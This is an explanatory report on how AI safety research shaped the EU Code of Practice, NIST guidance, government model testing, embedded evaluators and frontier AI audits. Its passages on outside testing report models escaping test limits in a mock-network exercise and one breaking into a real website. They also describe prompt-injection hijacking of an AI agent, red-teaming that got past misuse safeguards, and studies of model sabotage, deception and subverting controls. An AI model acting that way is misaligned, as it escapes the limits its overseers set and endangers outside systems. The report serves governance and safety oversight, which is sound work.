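After release, the company must report serious incidents involving its model. Counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must also send a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

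### How the methods reached the Code

Nearly all of these methods began in research groups or companies, and some of the same people worked on them at several stages.

Capability evaluations are the clearest example of a research method that the Code requires. Companies must assess both a model's capabilities and its "propensities". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew a similar distinction, arguing that developers should test both what a model can do and how inclined it is to do harm, then use the results in decisions about training and release. Earlier that year METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could act autonomously. Google DeepMind, where several of the paper's authors worked, based its safety framework of May 2024 on capability tests. Two other co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung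 (Centre for the Governance of AI), became a chair and a vice-chair for the Code.

METR did the most to bring *if-then thresholds* to companies. In September 2023 it proposed that developers name in advance the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous for their current safeguards, and pause if a model reached them before better safeguards were ready. Anthropic's first safety framework, published the same month, followed this approach, and METR later compared it with other companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Code's risk tiers have the same if-then structure. METR's template, which helps companies comply with the Code, draws on both the Code and *Common Elements*.

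The elicitation standard has a similar history. METR's 2024 guidelines warned testers about failures that an attacker could easily fix, such as a refusal or a broken tool. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy to require tests that take realistic attackers into account and use models without safety training. The Code includes both ideas, requiring testers to match likely misusers and companies to pay for engineers to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

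Human uplift studies are controlled trials that measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 100 people, half of them biology PhDs, worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. GPT-4 made at most a small difference, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic ran an uplift trial before it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025. The Code lists uplift studies only as one possible method, perhaps because they are slow and need many participants.

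The security rules have the most direct link to a single piece of research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, described attackers of increasing ability and the protection needed against each. Several companies used its security levels in their frameworks. Samwald and colleagues name the report as relevant guidance, and their definition of outside attackers is almost the same as one of RAND's categories. They describe about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, where RAND's figure was $1 million.

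Other drafters had also worked in the field. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes Matthias Samwald as a professor who has worked on evaluations. Two vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, came from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which Rajkumar co-founded. The drafters therefore probably knew the research well, but their backgrounds don't show who wrote which passage, and many outsiders commented on every draft.

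### What "state of the art" requires

The Code requires safety frameworks, evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling to be at least *state of the art*, a term it defines more strictly than everyday usage does. It means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where *best practice* is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available methods. METR reads this as a duty to exceed best practice.

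Under this definition, the university team's test may be state of the art if one company adopts it. Once all the leading companies accept it as the best method, it is only best practice, and a signatory has to look for something better. A developer therefore can't defend an old test just by showing that its rivals use it too.

Suppose the team publishes a better version six months after the model's release, and it finds attacks that the old one missed. The company must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has become materially weaker. The Code lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as one example, but the company doesn't have to rerun every evaluation whenever a paper appears. It must also review its framework at least once a year and be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office.

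As an exception to the standard, a company can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. The drafters also wanted to give credit to companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently by other means. The code leaves more room for new techniques than DO-178B did for mathematical proof, though a company still has to persuade an official that its alternative works.

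The hardest question is who decides which methods are at the forefront of research. A single promising paper may turn out to be wrong, and researchers often disagree about which test is best. The Code doesn't name a body to decide, so a lot depends on the AI Office's guidance and the questions it asks. Whether the standard can keep developers from continuing to use outdated methods also depends on how good the available methods are.

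### How much the Code copied and how much it added

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the Code's third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and international commitments. This is true of the Code's basic structure. It mostly copied frameworks, capability tests and system cards from the leading developers and extended them to companies that had done less.

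The Code added more to the range of risks that companies must address. Papadatos found that no company's framework fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's policy didn't address manipulation and was incomplete on cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control. He also considers the Code's requirements for risk modelling and risk estimation major advances, because companies typically checked whether a model had crossed a capability threshold without estimating how likely harm was to result.

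The Code also makes external tests the default for a new frontier model. Some developers had already invited METR or government institutes to test their models, but the developers could choose which models to share, for how long and with how much access. The Code's standards for validity, staffing and time may prove just as important, because they make it harder to count a hurried test as an evaluation.

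CSET likewise concluded that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Papadatos had contributed to the drafting process, so the agreement of an outside group adds some weight to his view. But both had to rely mainly on what companies published. A company may have modelled risks carefully without writing about it, or described a process that its staff rarely followed. The evidence that the Code went beyond companies' public promises is therefore stronger than the evidence that it went beyond their actual practice.

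### What companies objected to

External assessment was arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting, according to interface, a European think tank that supports it. CCIA Europe (2024), a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the second draft had revived an idea EU legislators had explicitly rejected. In March 2025 the group told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still contained "burdensome external risk assessments".

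Microsoft objected in more detail. The entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026) in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's lobbying register, lists papers the company sent to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft argued that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and computing budgets went far beyond normal practice. It also warned that committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment could lock in current methods.

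In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft proposed making external assessment optional. It pointed out that the AI Act allows internal or external testing, that few outsiders are qualified to test models, and that nobody has established criteria for judging their tests. Under its proposal, the code would have encouraged external assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks and the company lacked expertise but could find a qualified assessor.

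The final text still requires external evaluation, with two exceptions that roughly match Microsoft's conditions about additional risk and the availability of assessors. In-house expertise does not exempt a company, which seems reasonable because an expert team can still have a financial reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Microsoft's point about the shortage of evaluators is harder to dismiss, because if many companies want tests in the same month, some may have to use the exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

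The drafters made larger concessions on paperwork. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that a group of twelve digital industry associations had complained that the third draft's reporting duties were too cumbersome. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already dropped numerical performance indicators. The final text has 10 commitments on systemic risk, down from 16 in that draft.

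Some of Microsoft's specific requests succeeded. The company had objected to a separate assessment of each model's risks and safeguards just four weeks after the first notification to the Commission, often before training was complete. The final text instead requires a review of the whole framework, normally once a year. It specifies "adequate" staffing rather than a percentage of engineering hours, and the qualifications for evaluation teams are only indicative. Companies don't have to file separate reports on near misses, but they must include relevant patterns of near misses in serious incident reports. The drafters kept harmful manipulation among the compulsory risks, although Microsoft wanted it removed because it depends so much on the product built around a model.

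Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the final version's focus on results and the freedom to choose methods. The lobby group CCIA Europe acknowledged in *AI Act* (2025) that the safety measures were clearer but still called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", especially on external evaluation. Both descriptions have some basis, because the Code lets companies choose their tests but regulates in detail how well they must carry them out.

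### Signatories and companies that did not sign

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies to fewer of them, because many make smaller models to which only the transparency and copyright chapters apply. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

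xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted the same evaluation standards as OpenAI or Anthropic but must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for formal European standards, so CSET and Papadatos overstate the Code's effect when they describe this presumption as applying to companies that follow it.

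A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that the company do a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with the Code's. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information. Meta, which did not sign, could for example replace the Code's external evaluation with one by a second internal team, but it would have to explain why that team's results should be trusted as much. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour officials will look for, even in companies that refused to sign it.

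## How do NIST guidance and technical standards turn research into expected practice?

The closest thing the United States has to the Code is guidance from NIST, the measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and companies have to follow its AI guidance only if a law or contract requires it.

Such guidance can still bind developers in effect. If a gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer, a court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done. A published federal recommendation is convenient evidence of that, and auditors and large customers can also judge developers against it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches NIST's guidance on generative AI item by item with a private catalogue of compliance controls. A compliance team can use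 it to turn NIST's suggestions into checklist items without knowing the research behind them.

### The generative AI profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 divides risk management into four functions. A company *governs* by setting policies and responsibilities, *maps* a system's risks in the setting where it is used, *measures* them and *manages* them. The framework covers all kinds of AI, so in July 2024 NIST published a companion for models that generate text, images and other content. This companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the generative AI profile or AI 600-1, lists twelve risks. Four concern dangerous or abusive uses: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, violent or hateful content, and sexual abuse imagery. The other eight concern false statements, bias, disinformation, users' overreliance on models, privacy, copyright, environmental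 damage and faulty components from other suppliers.

NIST's list does not include loss of control, one of the four risks the Code requires developers to consider. NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out more speculative ones.

The profile suggests about 200 actions, each with a code that shows which part of the framework it falls under. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third action under Govern 1.3, which covers how much risk management a company needs. It recommends that a company write a test plan before developing a highly capable model, then check periodically whether the model could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

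As background for this advice, NIST cites OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and a RAND exercise in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. Neither study found that the models of the time gave significant help. NIST still recommended further checks, which makes sense because later models might help more. But both studies had a comparison group, and the recommended action doesn't mention one, so a company could follow it with a multiple-choice test.

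MS-2.7-007, under Measure, recommends *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The attacks it lists include prompt injection. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues, whose paper NIST cites, showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page and take control of an AI assistant that later read it. The action lists what a security team should look for, but doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many successes are too many.

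Tests for dangerous capabilities take up only a small part of the profile. The working group that informed it focused on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and tracing where a text or image came from. NIST warns that existing tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. For example, a model that passes a professional exam may still be unreliable in that profession.

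### The misuse guidance

AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (the part of NIST that became CAISI in 2025), is aimed more directly at frontier developers. The second and latest draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse its model, plan for those risks, protect the model from theft if necessary, measure the risks, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what it does. Each objective comes with practices, recommendations and examples of documents that could show that the developer followed them.

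The work starts with *threat profiles*. Each one describes a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability can need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use newly found software flaws differently.

The developer then estimates *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. In one of the draft's examples, a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of the time needed for an attack. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so an attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks cost hospitals $400 million a year, they would now cost $500 million, and the marginal risk would be $100 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so proportional. The figure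 could be lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if faster attacks attract more attackers.

The choice of baseline matters because the existing tools include other AI models. A developer that always compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones could find a small marginal risk each time, even as the total risk grows.

Some harmful tasks are too dangerous to test directly, so the draft describes substitutes. The closest is a safe version of the same task, such as making a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. Testers can also use a single difficult step of the attack, a different task that needs similar skills, or a clearly easier task. An easier task is informative mainly when the model fails. A model that cannot find a flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to find one in an operating system, but if it succeeds, testers need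 a harder test. In biology, easy tests have become less useful because leading models often match human experts on them.

A developer can also compare its model with a better-understood one. Suppose laboratory trials have shown that model A gives novices significant help. If model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory work, its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This comparison spares a small company an expensive trial, but it relies on the questions measuring the skill that mattered in the laboratory.

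### What changed between the drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had similar objectives but differed on several important points.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to capabilities, considering the company's risk tolerance |
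| Release | Release only if misuse risk is under adequate control | If it is not, decide whether to change or delay the release |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with other qualities |
| Effort in capability tests | Test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | "Maximize" the model's performance |
| Specialist advice | No separate appendices | Long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks |

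The second draft adds detail for testers and leaves more to managers' discretion. Industry had asked for some of this flexibility. SIIA, a trade association of software companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The second draft partly meets this request with a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked for risk thresholds in the final document.

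That final document has not appeared. The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. The project was still active in August 2025, according to an update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024).

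### How a finding about weak testing became advice

The advice on elicitation shows what a research finding can lose when it becomes guidance. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, returned to a Meta hacking benchmark on which language models had done badly. The team gave models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run programs, and let them attempt each task several times. The top score on tests of one common memory error rose from 0.05 to 1.00, revealing an ability that the original testing had missed. NIST's generative AI profile lists the study among its references.

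The second draft of AI 800-1 keeps the main lesson by recommending that testers get the best performance they can from a model through prompts, supporting software, further training or other means. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for the gap when they interpret the result. The appendix on cyberattacks gives more practical advice. It recommends that testers give the model the tools a human expert would use, read the records of failed attempts, and develop their setup on a separate set of tasks so that they don't tune it to the test itself.

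But the draft replaces a measured effect with the word "maximize", which has no obvious stopping point. It doesn't estimate how much a day or a month of work usually adds. A company that spent two days improving prompts and one that spent two months on further training could both claim to have followed the recommendation. The suggested documentation might not show the difference, because it covers prompts and settings in enough detail for someone to repeat the test, but not staff time or the approaches that testers never tried.

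Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a list of tools and a number of attempts copied from the 2024 study would soon have been out of date. The Code handles the problem better, because it sets standards for elicitation and testing time that an official can compare with a company's work.

### Benchmarks and statistics

NIST's later documents focus on measurement and do not address how much risk a developer may accept. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents an initial draft of AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. If the university team scores its mock-network test automatically, this advice could help a company run the test well, but not decide whether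 to run it.

Public comments are one way for new research to reach NIST's draft guidance. Princeton University researchers submitted their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

AI 800-3, from February 2026, is itself a research report. It distinguishes a model's score on the questions in a benchmark from its likely score on the larger pool of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 percent of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Its score on the larger pool could plausibly be from 64 to 76 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Asking the same questions again reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do on different questions.

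The report recommends a family of statistical methods called generalized linear mixed models, which analyse individual answers instead of only the total score. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27 percent chance if the difficulty is 2. Because many models answer the same questions, their combined results show which questions are hard. NIST tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. That would help a company decide whether a new model is really better at hacking than the last one, provided the questions measure hacking.

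NIST also maintains an online collection of measurement methods, and the university team could submit its test. A listing would make the test easier to find, but NIST states that inclusion is not an endorsement. In a separate programme, the agency now tests models on hidden data so that developers cannot train on the answers. It is starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

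### How laws and contracts refer to guidance

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The description can be general, and the law doesn't name a document they must follow. But developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so if a company commits in its framework to a particular NIST practice, that voluntary practice becomes enforceable. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to write that the company's approach is "informed by" NIST guidance without committing it to specific practices.

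SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's own rules on incident reports, if the document sets standards at least as strict and the state has designated it.

Other states have offered companies a *safe harbour*, which protects them from liability if they follow a recognised framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. If NIST revises the profile, the requirements for the Texas defence could therefore change. The protection matters little for most frontier safety tests, because the law mainly prohibits intentional abuses such as building a system to encourage self-harm.

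Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination included a defence for companies that followed NIST's framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations. The law is a weaker example because in 2025 legislators failed to agree on how to rewrite it and postponed its start from February to June 2026.

Government contracts can make guidance compulsory without a new law. Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information must follow NIST's security requirements because their contracts require it. An agency buying an AI model could require the seller to test it according to AI 800-2, and NIST lists procurers among the intended readers of AI 800-3.

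So far, these provisions favour general documents over specific ones. Lawmakers can easily cite the finished profile and ISO/IEC 42001, but the most detailed American advice on testing for misuse is still a draft.

### Formal standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. To meet it, a company must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. The standard doesn't require any particular test for dangerous capabilities, so a company could earn a certificate with a weak test of its model's hacking ability if it planned, recorded and reviewed the testing properly.

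Formal standards take a long time to develop because national delegations and experts from competing companies must agree on a text, publish drafts, answer comments and vote. An ISO standard typically takes about three years. A frontier model and the tests written for it can be out of date long before then.

Standards committees also agree more easily on management requirements than on tests. Two companies that measure a model's hacking ability differently can both accept a rule that they must document their method. Choosing one method would favor the company that already uses it, and the committee would need evidence that different laboratories get the same result with it. Management standards also suit auditors, who have certified similar management systems for quality and information security for decades.

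Europe's experience shows both problems. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October they agreed to shorten their procedures, allowing some drafts to skip the final vote. Later that month the first draft standard, on quality management, reached public consultation. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. These standards do not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so frontier developers still depend on the Code.

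### Evidence that developers use the documents

Companies that cite NIST are much easier to find than tests that changed because of it. Microsoft organised its 2024 report on responsible AI around the functions in NIST's framework, which are govern, map, measure and manage. The framework clearly influenced how the company presents its work, but the report's structure doesn't show whether engineers test models differently.

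Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, is stronger evidence because an outside auditor examined the company's management system. However, it shows that Anthropic adopted a management process, not any particular safety test.

Official evaluators have also begun to cite NIST's newer guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for more detail on testing agents. This helps the guidance spread, but the citation is little evidence of what companies do.

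A developer's policy may match NIST's guidance without NIST being the cause. METR's advice on elicitation came out four months before the first draft of AI 800-1, so when Anthropic revised its policy that October, it could have taken the idea from either document or from its own researchers. An internal test plan that cited a NIST publication as the reason for a change would be much better evidence of NIST's influence.

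## What do government testing and outside audits add?

A developer that follows NIST's guidance still judges its own work. Government testers and, since 2026, private auditors also examine that work and have found flaws that the developers' staff missed. How much they see and what they may publish depend mostly on terms the developers have accepted voluntarily.

### The British and American institutes

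Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help the companies secure their systems.

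The institute can't force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but think its access is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. A law could require companies to provide access, but in December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas.

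The American centre signed its first agreements in 2024, gaining access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. It now has agreements with five companies and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more money.

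The executive order of June 2026 set up a separate, more secretive American scheme, a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors. Participating developers give the government access to a model that meets the standard for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the text, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for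 testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can't adopt an unpublished test, so this one can change their practice only as far as officials share its details or results.

### How outside testing led to fixes

The British institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 was much more open, at least between the two parties. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's testers tried to get past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. They started in May and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5.

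OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

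The teams met about once a week. The testers reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its policies and in the training of its classifiers (models that detect dangerous content). OpenAI also began testing its monitoring system against a set of attacks that the institute had discovered. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Anyone developing a new attack that worked against all the safeguards would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

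The American centre examined the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two flaws that at first looked harmless. The centre's testers combined them with a way to hijack the agent and showed that an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

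Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also gave them access to models with different levels of protection and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one attack that disguised harmful conversations so well that the company restructured the safeguard instead of patching a single flaw.

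Outsiders can also improve a developer's tests without running them. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous so that it could estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their advice changed the final procedure, and the company published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

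Cause is easier to establish in these cases than with safety frameworks, because the developers responded to specific weaknesses that outsiders had pointed out. But the companies chose which successes to describe. NIST has endorsed the accounts of its centre's work, though it also has an interest in showing results. Neither company reported how many weaknesses it left unfixed.

Private testers usually have less freedom to speak. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the result. Under contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. A tester who found a serious weakness in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to publish it.

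Deep access also creates risks. On 25 July 2026 the British institute began a cyberattack test on a mock network. It had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. The institute later identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute noticed unusual activity after three days and contained it within about an hour. That week, the private testing company Irregular told OpenAI that one of its tests had accidentally been connected to the internet and that a model had broken into a real website. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. A university team that wanted a model without safeguards for its own mock network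 would probably now face more questions about how it would contain the model.

### How Inspect spreads the institute's methods

The British institute also influences developers through software. It built a program called Inspect to run its own evaluations and made it freely available in May 2024. An evaluator writes a set of problems, specifies how the model should work on them and which tools it can use, and adds a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can then run the same evaluation on many models and record what each one did.

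If the university team wrote its cyberattack test for Inspect, a developer could run it with much less adaptation, though good elicitation would take just as much work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. Anthropic built its Petri tool, released in October 2025, on one of them, Inspect. Petri uses one model to hold test conversations with another and look for deception or other bad behaviour. The institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat and compare, but it can also spread weak tests.

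### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while a company is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

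Anthropic has come closest to this. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR had less access in earlier reviews. For a 2025 pilot, it received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions to the public version were justified.

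METR published its first results from the new arrangement on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Without an outside review, the public might never have learned that this was in doubt.

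However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. It had announced in October that it could not veto METR's reports and could require redactions only in narrow categories, but METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and explain which kinds of evidence were missing.

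Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. This is the stronger objection, because Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but those examiners have legal powers. METR's public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that its social ties do not prevent criticism.

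OpenAI has been more cautious. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot covering training, evaluation and internal use.

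The table compares three of these arrangements with the audits that Illinois will require.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in it, but it can end the access | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic can require redactions |
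| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls; six people for four months | Apollo works within agreed limits on access | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception; six weeks | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI must approve its staff | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |
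| Illinois audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and internal controls; every year | The developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result; neither may have a financial interest in the other | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

### What Illinois and the White House ask of auditors

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Developers must show auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require them to read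 the material on the premises and can restrict their notes. Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

A developer could pass the audit with weak tests, because the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same weakness. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI safety.

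The law also makes it harder to avoid an audit by following federal rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own requirements only if the federal rules require substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

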